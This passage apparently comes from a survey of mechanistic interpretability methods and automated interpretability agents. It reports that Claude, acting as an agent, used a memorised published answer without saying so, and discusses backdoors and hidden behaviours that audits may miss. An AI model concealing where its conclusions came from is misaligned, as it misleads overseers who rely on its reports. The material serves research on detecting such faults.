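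Once the library was complete, the software compared every head with all the programs written for its model and chose the best match. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best match was a program Claude had written for a different head. TinyLlama's heads had an average similarity of 28% to their own programs and 67% to the best ones. Claude evidently often failed to infer a head's rule from its examples, but choosing among hundreds of attempts compensated for this. The average similarities for the best programs are higher in the main results, at 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, than in the appendix, where the GPT-2 figure is 61%.

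The researchers then put the programs' patterns into the running models, starting with the best matches. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by only 16%. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, and a 16% rise would take it to 11.6. Replacing just 5% of TinyLlama's heads with a cruder substitute based on position raised its perplexity by more than 1,000%. On six multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning, the models did about as well as before with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced. Each test had only 200 questions, so a loss of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

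"Replacing a head" also overstates what the programs do, because they only determine where the head looks. The head's original weights still determined what information it moved. A program for an induction head could find the right earlier token, but the network would still do the copying.

The replaced heads were also the easiest to describe. Many heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token, whatever the text. Heads in language models often do this when they have no useful information to move, so a program for such a head can be accurate without explaining much. Earlier researchers had found that many heads can simply be deleted. Hayes and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their results, because some models did slightly better on the tests after a few replacements.

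BERT's heads were the hardest to imitate, perhaps because attention in both directions allows more complicated patterns. In GPT-2, earlier layers were generally harder to imitate than later ones, while in Llama-3B the poor matches were scattered throughout the model. A substantial share of heads scored below 60%, and none of the four models has a complete set of good programs.

### Tracing one answer through a substitute model

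Attention heads move information around, but much of the computation happens in the layers of neurons between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduces a substitute for those layers called a cross-layer transcoder, which is made of features like those of a sparse autoencoder. Instead of reconstructing activations, the transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer.

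Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. This arrangement shortens explanations. For a question about Copenhagen, a version without cross-layer connections produced a chain of seven steps, each consisting of Copenhagen features that activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter account is easier to read, but if the model really does build up the signal in stages, it is also less faithful to the mechanism.

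For an 18-layer model, the largest substitute had 10 million features. When the researchers ran it in place of the neurons, its top prediction for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the substitute so that its output exactly matches the original model's. They run the original on the prompt, record the difference between the features' output and the neurons' output at each layer, and add that difference back as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is no evidence that the explanation is right.

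With attention fixed, the direct effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the first feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each of these effects. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes about nine tenths of the nodes, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained, and may still leave tens of thousands of arrows.

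The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, is one of the clearest. Along one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum at around 92. Together, the paths produce 95. Unlike in the ripple-carry adder, no carry passes from one column to the next.

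When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91 instead. The graph correctly showed two largely separate paths, but it did not yield a rule that predicts every result.

Arithmetic also let the researchers check their labels. Based on examples of ordinary text, they had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5. When they looked at its activation on all 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it represented the pair 6 and 9. There is no such complete list of cases for a feature involved in refusing requests.

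### What the graphs explain, and what they leave out

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to many of Haiku's behaviours. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The paper warns that its published examples are the successes, and that even in these cases the method captures only a small part of the mechanism.

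Some successes are convincing. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model uses a rule in which the state is a variable (find the state, then name its capital) rather than a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, although the graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

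In another case, the model was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and changing them changed the ending. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the substitute may lack the features needed to detect it.

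Many of the graphs' omissions come from holding the attention patterns fixed. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the "B" in the question but did not explain why the model attended to it rather than to A or C. The graphs have the same gap for induction heads, which researchers had already explained by other means.

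Error nodes cause a different kind of gap. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal began. The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for well-known names suppress. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher has to ask why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive.

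A graph also covers only one prompt, and a rule should cover many. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Two graphs can therefore look different even when the model is doing much the same thing. To handle this, people merge related features into groups by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no version produced all the groups they needed.

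The substitute's connections between features are the same for every prompt, so in principle someone could read general rules from them. But many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. When the researchers considered only features involved in addition, most of the connections made sense, but elsewhere they found them hard to understand.

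The most direct test of fidelity is to make the same change in the substitute and the original network and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single step in a graph is better supported than a long chain of steps.

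Anthropic has since released software for making these graphs, so other groups can check the method on models with public weights, which Haiku does not have. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Training a network with few connections

Substitutes are necessary because ordinary models are tangled. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this tangling during training. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

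The OpenAI researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the activation of everything else was fixed at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

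One task was to close a piece of quoted text. Python allows single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or a single channel that carries information in or out of a layer. In the first layer, one neuron detects either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal from there. Written as a rule, with $j$ for the position of the opening mark, the model computes

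$$t_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{for a double mark} \\ -1 & \text{for a single mark} \end{cases} \qquad \text{and closes with a double mark if } t_j > 0.$$

This simplifies the numbers but keeps every step. It also includes why the head attends to the positions it does, which an attribution graph would omit.

Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. With two opening brackets in 20 tokens, the average is 0.10, and the model correctly closes with two. If the inner list grows until the text is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05, and this mechanism predicts that the model will wrongly close with one.

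Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the full model. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list would make the model close the list with two brackets, and it did. The long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability. Few explanations of language models have passed such a demanding test, since the researchers had to use the mechanism to predict mistakes on inputs unlike those they had derived it from.

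However, people did a lot of the work. Each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues explained in detail took a researcher roughly a day, partly because the software had left in unnecessary nodes. They chose those three because they seemed simple. They also knew the task in advance, whereas someone who started from the weights would not know which connections belonged together. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9, so tracing it without knowing the task seems feasible. But the main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the parts that the simple account leaves out have another 1,217.

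### The cost of sparsity, and whether it helps with existing models

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

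For existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates activations between the two. In a test with four-layer models, they gave the dense model text that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark and translated the change across the bridge. This made the dense model much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

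This is evidence that the two models represent some things in corresponding ways, but it doesn't show that they compute them in the same way. The researchers also chose both signals by hand. They suggest training a sparse model to match a frontier model on one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. That would take fewer resources than covering everything the model does, but it would require knowing which inputs bring out the behaviour.

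*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have an explanation of their own, far more than in dense models. But one weight can contribute to several circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that fits one kind of text may fail on another.

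### Splitting up the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition also works with weights, but it starts from an already trained network. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original, and tries to arrange them so that each input needs only a few. Unlike activations, the weights stay the same for every input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that descriptions based on activations make it hard to edit a model precisely or predict what it will do on data unlike the data researchers studied.

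A matrix with four weights shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, the full matrix gives $(3, 3)$. The first component alone gives the same answer, because the second gives $(0, 0)$. For the input $(1, -1)$, only the second component contributes. If the network only receives multiples of these two inputs, the split separates two mechanisms, and someone could remove one without affecting the other.

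But the same matrix also splits into its two columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now both earlier inputs need both components. This split would be better if the network received $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ instead. The weights alone do not determine which components are the real mechanisms, so the method also needs information about which inputs the network handles.

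Researchers test whether an input needs a component by ablating the component and checking whether the output stays the same. Earlier methods of this kind found induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy version of the task. But components that seem unnecessary when ablated one at a time may matter together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces a version called adversarial parameter decomposition to address some of the earlier methods' shortcomings. The name suggests that it searches for the combinations of components whose removal changes the output most, which would be a stricter test than removing components at random.

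Another approach uses activations to choose between possible splits. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) breaks up the activations and weights together, and ties each component to the features it reads or writes. In the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-8B, this method recovered mechanisms behind a well-known circuit, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once. Researchers had worked out this circuit by hand in GPT-2 years earlier, so it is a useful check on the method, but a previously unknown mechanism would be harder to judge.

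The main obstacle to decomposing whole models has been the amount of computation required. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced it by looking only for the components that process inputs of interest, while one large catch-all component handles everything else. From a four-layer language model, they extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The extraction took about 7% of the computation used for a published decomposition of the whole model. In a 12-layer model, they removed some memorised sequences and rewired others, with negligible side effects on other inputs.

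Those edits are good evidence of fidelity, because a wrong account of which weights store a sequence would probably have damaged something else. But someone has to choose what a targeted search looks for, so a backdoor with an unknown trigger would stay unexplained in the catch-all component. The components are also still matrices of numbers. To turn one into a principle, someone has to work out which inputs it responds to, what it outputs and how to express that in words or code.

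### How the methods compare

| Method | Coverage | Evidence of fidelity | Beyond single prompts | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for attention heads (Hayes and colleagues) | Where heads look, but not what they move | 16% higher perplexity with a quarter of heads replaced | Yes, with tests on other kinds of text | Low once the software is set up |
| Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) | Layers of neurons, with attention fixed | Substitute matches the top token on half of selected prompts, and many interventions work as expected | Little, apart from narrow areas such as addition | High, because people label and group the features |
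| Weight-sparse transformers (Gao and colleagues) | Complete circuits for simple tasks in specially trained models | Researchers predicted new errors from a circuit | Yes, across a task | About a day per circuit |
| Parameter decomposition (Vigouroux and Sharkey) | Weights that process chosen inputs | Edits had negligible side effects | Yes, because the weights are the same for every input | People choose the target and interpret the components |

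The methods cannot be ranked from the evidence in the third column, because each figure measures something different. Nobody has run all of these methods on one model and one behaviour. The quotation-mark task would suit such a comparison, because researchers already know how a sparse model does it, and dense models can do it too.

Programs for attention heads seem to fill a gap in attribution graphs, which take attention patterns as given. But Hayes and colleagues' programs compute a pattern from the text alone, while a real head works from activations that earlier layers have already processed. This makes no difference for a head that attends to the first token or the current one. The head that finds the right option in a multiple-choice question, however, depends on the model having already identified 1945 as correct, so a program imitating it from the text would also have to encode the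 relevant history. A better program for such a head would take features as its input, which would first require a reliable way to find and name them.

Human labour also limits which behaviours researchers can explain. At a day per circuit, one person could describe perhaps 250 behaviours in a working year, if all were as simple as closing a quotation. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think making sense of them may require automated interpretability. They also suspect that a lack of good parts to work with has held back automation, and hope that sparse circuits will supply those parts.

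## Handing the work to AI systems

Describing all 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B would take one person about 137 working years at ten minutes per neuron, not counting time spent tracing connections. Extracting principles from a model that size therefore depends on software to do the analysis. Language models already describe neurons and write programs that imitate attention heads. People decided in advance which experiments to run in those projects, but an interpretability agent chooses the experiments too.

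### How an interpretability agent works

The agent starts with a question about part of a network, such as what makes a certain neuron active. A language model proposes an answer, uses software tools to test it, and revises it based on the results. When the evidence seems sufficient, it writes a report. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presented MAIA, an early agent of this kind, and tested it on networks that process images. MAIA could find the images that activated a neuron most, generate new images and edit existing ones.

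Suppose such an agent had to explain the cat-and-car neuron. It would retrieve the images that activate the neuron most strongly and might guess "cats and cars". To test this guess, it could generate images of a V-shaped flame and a cat with an unusually round face. If only the flame activated the neuron, the agent would replace its guess with one about shape. A program that labels neurons in one pass would have kept the label "cats and cars".

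InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando presented in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (May 2026), does the same with text. For each candidate description of a feature, it writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model and scores the description on seven measures. A one-pass label for one feature in a Gemma 2 model was "knowledge and understanding" of technology and troubleshooting, but passages that fitted this label activated the feature no more than the passages that shouldn't. InterpAgent's best revision was informal French in discussions of technology, and with this description the activations for the two sets of passages differed by about 2.5 standard deviations.

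The overall results are less convincing. One of InterpAgent's revisions ranked above the one-pass label for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each label competed against up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The two stronger models did about that well, and GPT-4o mini did worse. Comparing the original label with only the final revision, on new passages, would be more informative.

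Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tested whether InterpAgent could recover neurons that people had already found. They used a weight-sparse model in which Gao and colleagues had traced how the network closes a quotation, and wrote 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python code. The software then looked for neurons that separated one kind from the others. In under two minutes, it found two of the four neurons that Gao and colleagues had taken about a day to identify by hand. One responds to double quotation marks and the other to single ones.

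The agent found relevant neurons quickly, but nobody could have reconstructed the hand-extracted rule from them alone, because the agent missed the two neurons that the rule depends on. It missed the neuron that detects either kind of quotation mark because that neuron doesn't distinguish single from double. It missed the neuron whose sign shows which kind is present because it measured activations at a different point. People had also told the agent to compare single and double quotation marks.

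Checking whether AI-written descriptions of a model's features are right is a bigger obstacle than the cost of producing them. Running InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini cost about $0.006 per feature. At that rate, covering all the neurons in Qwen3-32B would cost $10,000. With GPT-5.4, the estimate is about $200,000.

### Why agreement with experts can mislead

One way to test an interpretability agent is to give it a circuit that people have already explained and compare its explanation with theirs. In March 2026, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this with six published circuit analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of a circuit and 20 example prompts. It could examine which tokens an attention head attends to, replace a component's output with its output on another prompt, or convert intermediate activations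 directly into next-token predictions. In each round, it wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to have the same function, and GPT-5 compared the descriptions with the published ones.

The agent came fairly close to the experts. So did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve its agreement with the experts.

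Part of the problem is that the published answers can be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked this description on 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the published description would have lost marks.

Claude had also memorised at least one answer. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads and their roles in the well-known GPT-2 circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. During the analysis it did not mention recognising the task, and its explanations mostly used different terms from the original paper, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed the memorisation. For another circuit, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

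To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed the results with scrambled versions. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled part exceeded 70%, then dropped substantially. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's performance, but it may have helped the agent cope with moderate noise.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers exchanged the weights that determine where the heads look, then separately those that determine what they copy. They averaged the two changes in the next-token probabilities to get a distance between the heads. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The score is

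$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head behaves more like the heads in another group.

For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21 on average, the agent's 0.03, the simpler system's −0.08 and random groups −0.28. Across the five circuits tested this way, the agent beat the simpler system on two and was slightly behind on three. The measure can't be memorised from a paper, but it depends only on how the heads are grouped, so an agent that grouped them perfectly but described every group wrongly would score the same as one that also described them correctly.

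### Testing agents on circuits with known programs

In a June 2026 study, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues avoided both problems with published answers by using 84 small transformers derived from known RASP programs. The transformers had been retrained so that their weights resembled those of ordinary models. The programs gave the correct role of each of 163 components, and the agent was unlikely to have read about them.

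Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it by changing the component's activations. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. They also ran it with three of those models on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or appears to use, when adding three numbers.

| Model running HyVE | Identified the circuit's task | Quality of planned tests, out of 2 | Code that ran without error | Correct descriptions in Llama-3-8B, out of 10 |
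|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 1.71 | 52% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 1.24 | 93% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 1.41 | 80% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 0.71 | 62% | Not tried |

The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations. Most failures came in testing. Some plans tested only part of the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks identified fell by 1 to 14 percentage points.

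Gemini was best at identifying the artificial circuits' tasks but worst on Llama, where it often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but this reversal suggests that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

On 31 of the circuits, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Those answers could describe the behaviour correctly but provide no evidence about the mechanism.

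HyVE and the agent in Haklay and colleagues' study also started from circuits that others had already located. A fully automatic procedure would have to find the circuit and decide which behaviour to explain.

### Training a model to describe activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In their example, a model has learned to play Taboo, hinting at the word "tree" without saying it. When asked about that model's activations, the oracle reveals both the goal and the word.

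The oracle needs a question. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, doesn't. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a description, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for a small reconstruction error:

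$$\text{reward} = -\|h - R(V(h))\|^2.$$

This works like a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the list of features, so nobody has to label the features afterwards. But the English comes only partly from the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training was unstable when both parts began as plain copies of the target model, so the developers first trained them on Claude's summaries of the text that preceded each activation.

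### How to detect a fluent but false description

The reward doesn't require the description to be true. A verbalizer could write "a soup recipe" whenever the activations concerned tax law, and if the reconstructor learned this code, the reward would be just as high. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But simple linear classifiers were better than the descriptions at determining what the same activations represented.

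A description can also be true without giving any information about the model's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. For example, if a user mentions being a nurse, an oracle that outputs "the user is a nurse" may only be repeating what it reconstructed from the prompt.

One way to detect this is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used four base models, each fine-tuned in three versions to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". On identical text, the descriptions named different words for the three versions, which rereading the prompt can't explain. But they named the secret word at only 14% to 27% of positions, so an investigator who didn't know the word would have to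 pick it out from many other descriptions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) narrowed the search by describing how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's, which recovered the secret word for most of their models.

Researchers can also swap in an activation from a different input and check whether the description changes to match, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does for a related method. Or they can test whether a model answers questions about a text more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B about hidden attributes of texts, such as the native language of people who wrote essays in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when given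 descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions evidently brought out information that the model had but didn't state when asked directly.

None of these checks shows whether a description correctly identifies the cause of a behaviour. To test that, someone has to derive a prediction from the description and run the experiment.

### Whether the descriptions help to predict behaviour

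In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built such experiments on a large scale. Their pipeline, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt to find out what caused the behaviour.

Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, was wrong about the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function took the parameters "max" and "min" and returned values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names suggested a range, which had apparently misled the model.

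The researchers used these experiments to test activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to one of these three tools. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points.

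None of the tools improved the predictions for either model studied. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the thing the edit changed, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

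The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted secrets. Such a secret stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so a tool that lists the concepts present adds little. Even with implanted behaviours, the benefit varies. *AuditBench* (2026), which covers 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, found that tools for questioning a model from outside worked best overall, and that agents often failed to use relevant evidence the tools gave them.

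This result applies only to reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor intervene on the network, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. They note that getting the missing causal information may require access to weights or circuits. An agent that edits prompts produced plausible explanations for $1 to $2 each, but those are rules about behaviour and don't describe a mechanism.

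To test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that either had special knowledge of itself.

### Which internal content a model can put into words

A possible reason why verbal reports leave out so much is that most of a model's processing isn't in a form it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, studies this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later, averaged over many contexts. Leaving out rescaling steps, it computes

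$$\text{word scores} = W_U\,\bar{J}_\ell\,h_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $\bar{J}_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change there on the final layer, and $W_U$ converts the final layer into scores for words.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the content that the lens picks out to the "global workspace" in a theory of consciousness, where a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they conclude that most processing stays automatic and inaccessible. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache locate the reportable content in a band of intermediate layers.

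If this is right, a tool that reads only content that a model is ready to output in words would miss many of the steps needed to explain the mechanism. Researchers might still be able to describe those steps from outside, as Gao and colleagues did when they explained how a model closes a quotation without relying on the model's own description. The lens may also miss content that matters only in unusual contexts, because it averages over many contexts.

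### Would stronger AI make extraction feasible?

The argument for relying on AI labour is that agents already propose sensible hypotheses cheaply, and the models behind them keep improving. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando expect interpretability agents to improve with those models. This is plausible because much of HyVE's trouble came from faulty code and incomplete tests, which better models should reduce. Many copies of an agent can also run at once, so analysing a million components need not take a million times as long as analysing one.

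But the networks to be explained are growing too. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that in the 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons, scores rose slowly as the model writing the descriptions got larger and fell sharply as the model being studied got larger. Stronger explainers help only if they improve faster than the networks they study become harder to explain. The 2023 scores may exaggerate the difficulty, because the study judged single-pass labels by a strict standard, but nobody has shown that the trend has reversed for agents.

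A strong AI explainer would itself be a network that nobody understands. Claude did not disclose that it had recognised a published circuit. This omission was probably harmless, but it shows that a report can leave out where its conclusions came from. If the explainer and the model it studies were trained similarly, they might share a blind spot, or even a backdoor that the explainer failed to mention. Using a second AI system to review the first would help only to the extent that their errors were independent.

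People also have to understand the result. For the Dallas question, software selected the neurons, and someone then had to narrow them down to a few that readers could follow. An AI system could make that choice, but readers would then depend on its judgement about what to leave out. The three agent studies compared the explanations with reference answers or scored them with software. None measured whether people could use the explanations to predict what a network would do.

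### Whether checking is easier than finding

People could rely on an explainer they don't understand if checking its work were much easier than doing it. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on this being true of proofs. Checking an explanation of a network saves less work, and how much it saves varies with the claim.

It is largest when someone wants to refute a claim. An agent may need many attempts to find an input that breaks a rule, but anyone can then run the network on that input. Finding CHIVE's explanation of Gemma's error took a series of experiments, but repeating the decisive one only requires changing two names and reading 30 responses. Wurm's results suggest that confirming a rule holds for every input can be much harder.

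HyVE's hypotheses were usually reasonable, and most of the trouble came in testing them. This seems to contradict the idea that checking an explanation is easier than finding one, but designing a decisive test is part of finding the explanation, because a hypothesis can fit the observations and still be wrong. Once an agent has supplied the test and working code, another researcher can inspect and rerun both with less effort than it took to produce them. This is a reason to prefer agents that deliver their experiments along with their conclusions.

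When an explainer makes millions of claims, people could check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen descriptions all passed a reliable test, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the descriptions were wrong. For Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons, that would still allow about 16,000 wrong descriptions. A random sample would probably miss a handful of wrong descriptions that concealed a backdoor, and checking the explainer's claims can't reveal a mechanism it left out.

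## Which intermediate results would count as progress

A complete, readable description of a leading language model is a distant goal at best, so judgements about whether extraction can work must rest on smaller results. Researchers disagree about which of these matter. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at measures that make models safer, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding. A result that is major progress toward one of these aims can be irrelevant to the other. They also point to recent calls for falsifiable claims, which in the debate about feasibility means asking which result would change each side's mind.

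### A deadline for detecting problems

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic, the company he runs, would aim by 2027 for interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model. He also bet that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a check-up that reveals a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argued that such tools are needed because a deceptive model's outward behaviour is poor evidence of its honesty. He also pointed to the field's pace, writing that a year earlier nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it.

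He described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. The tools evidently helped, but those teams might have succeeded without them. In the AuditBench study of models with hidden behaviours, tools for questioning a model from outside worked best.

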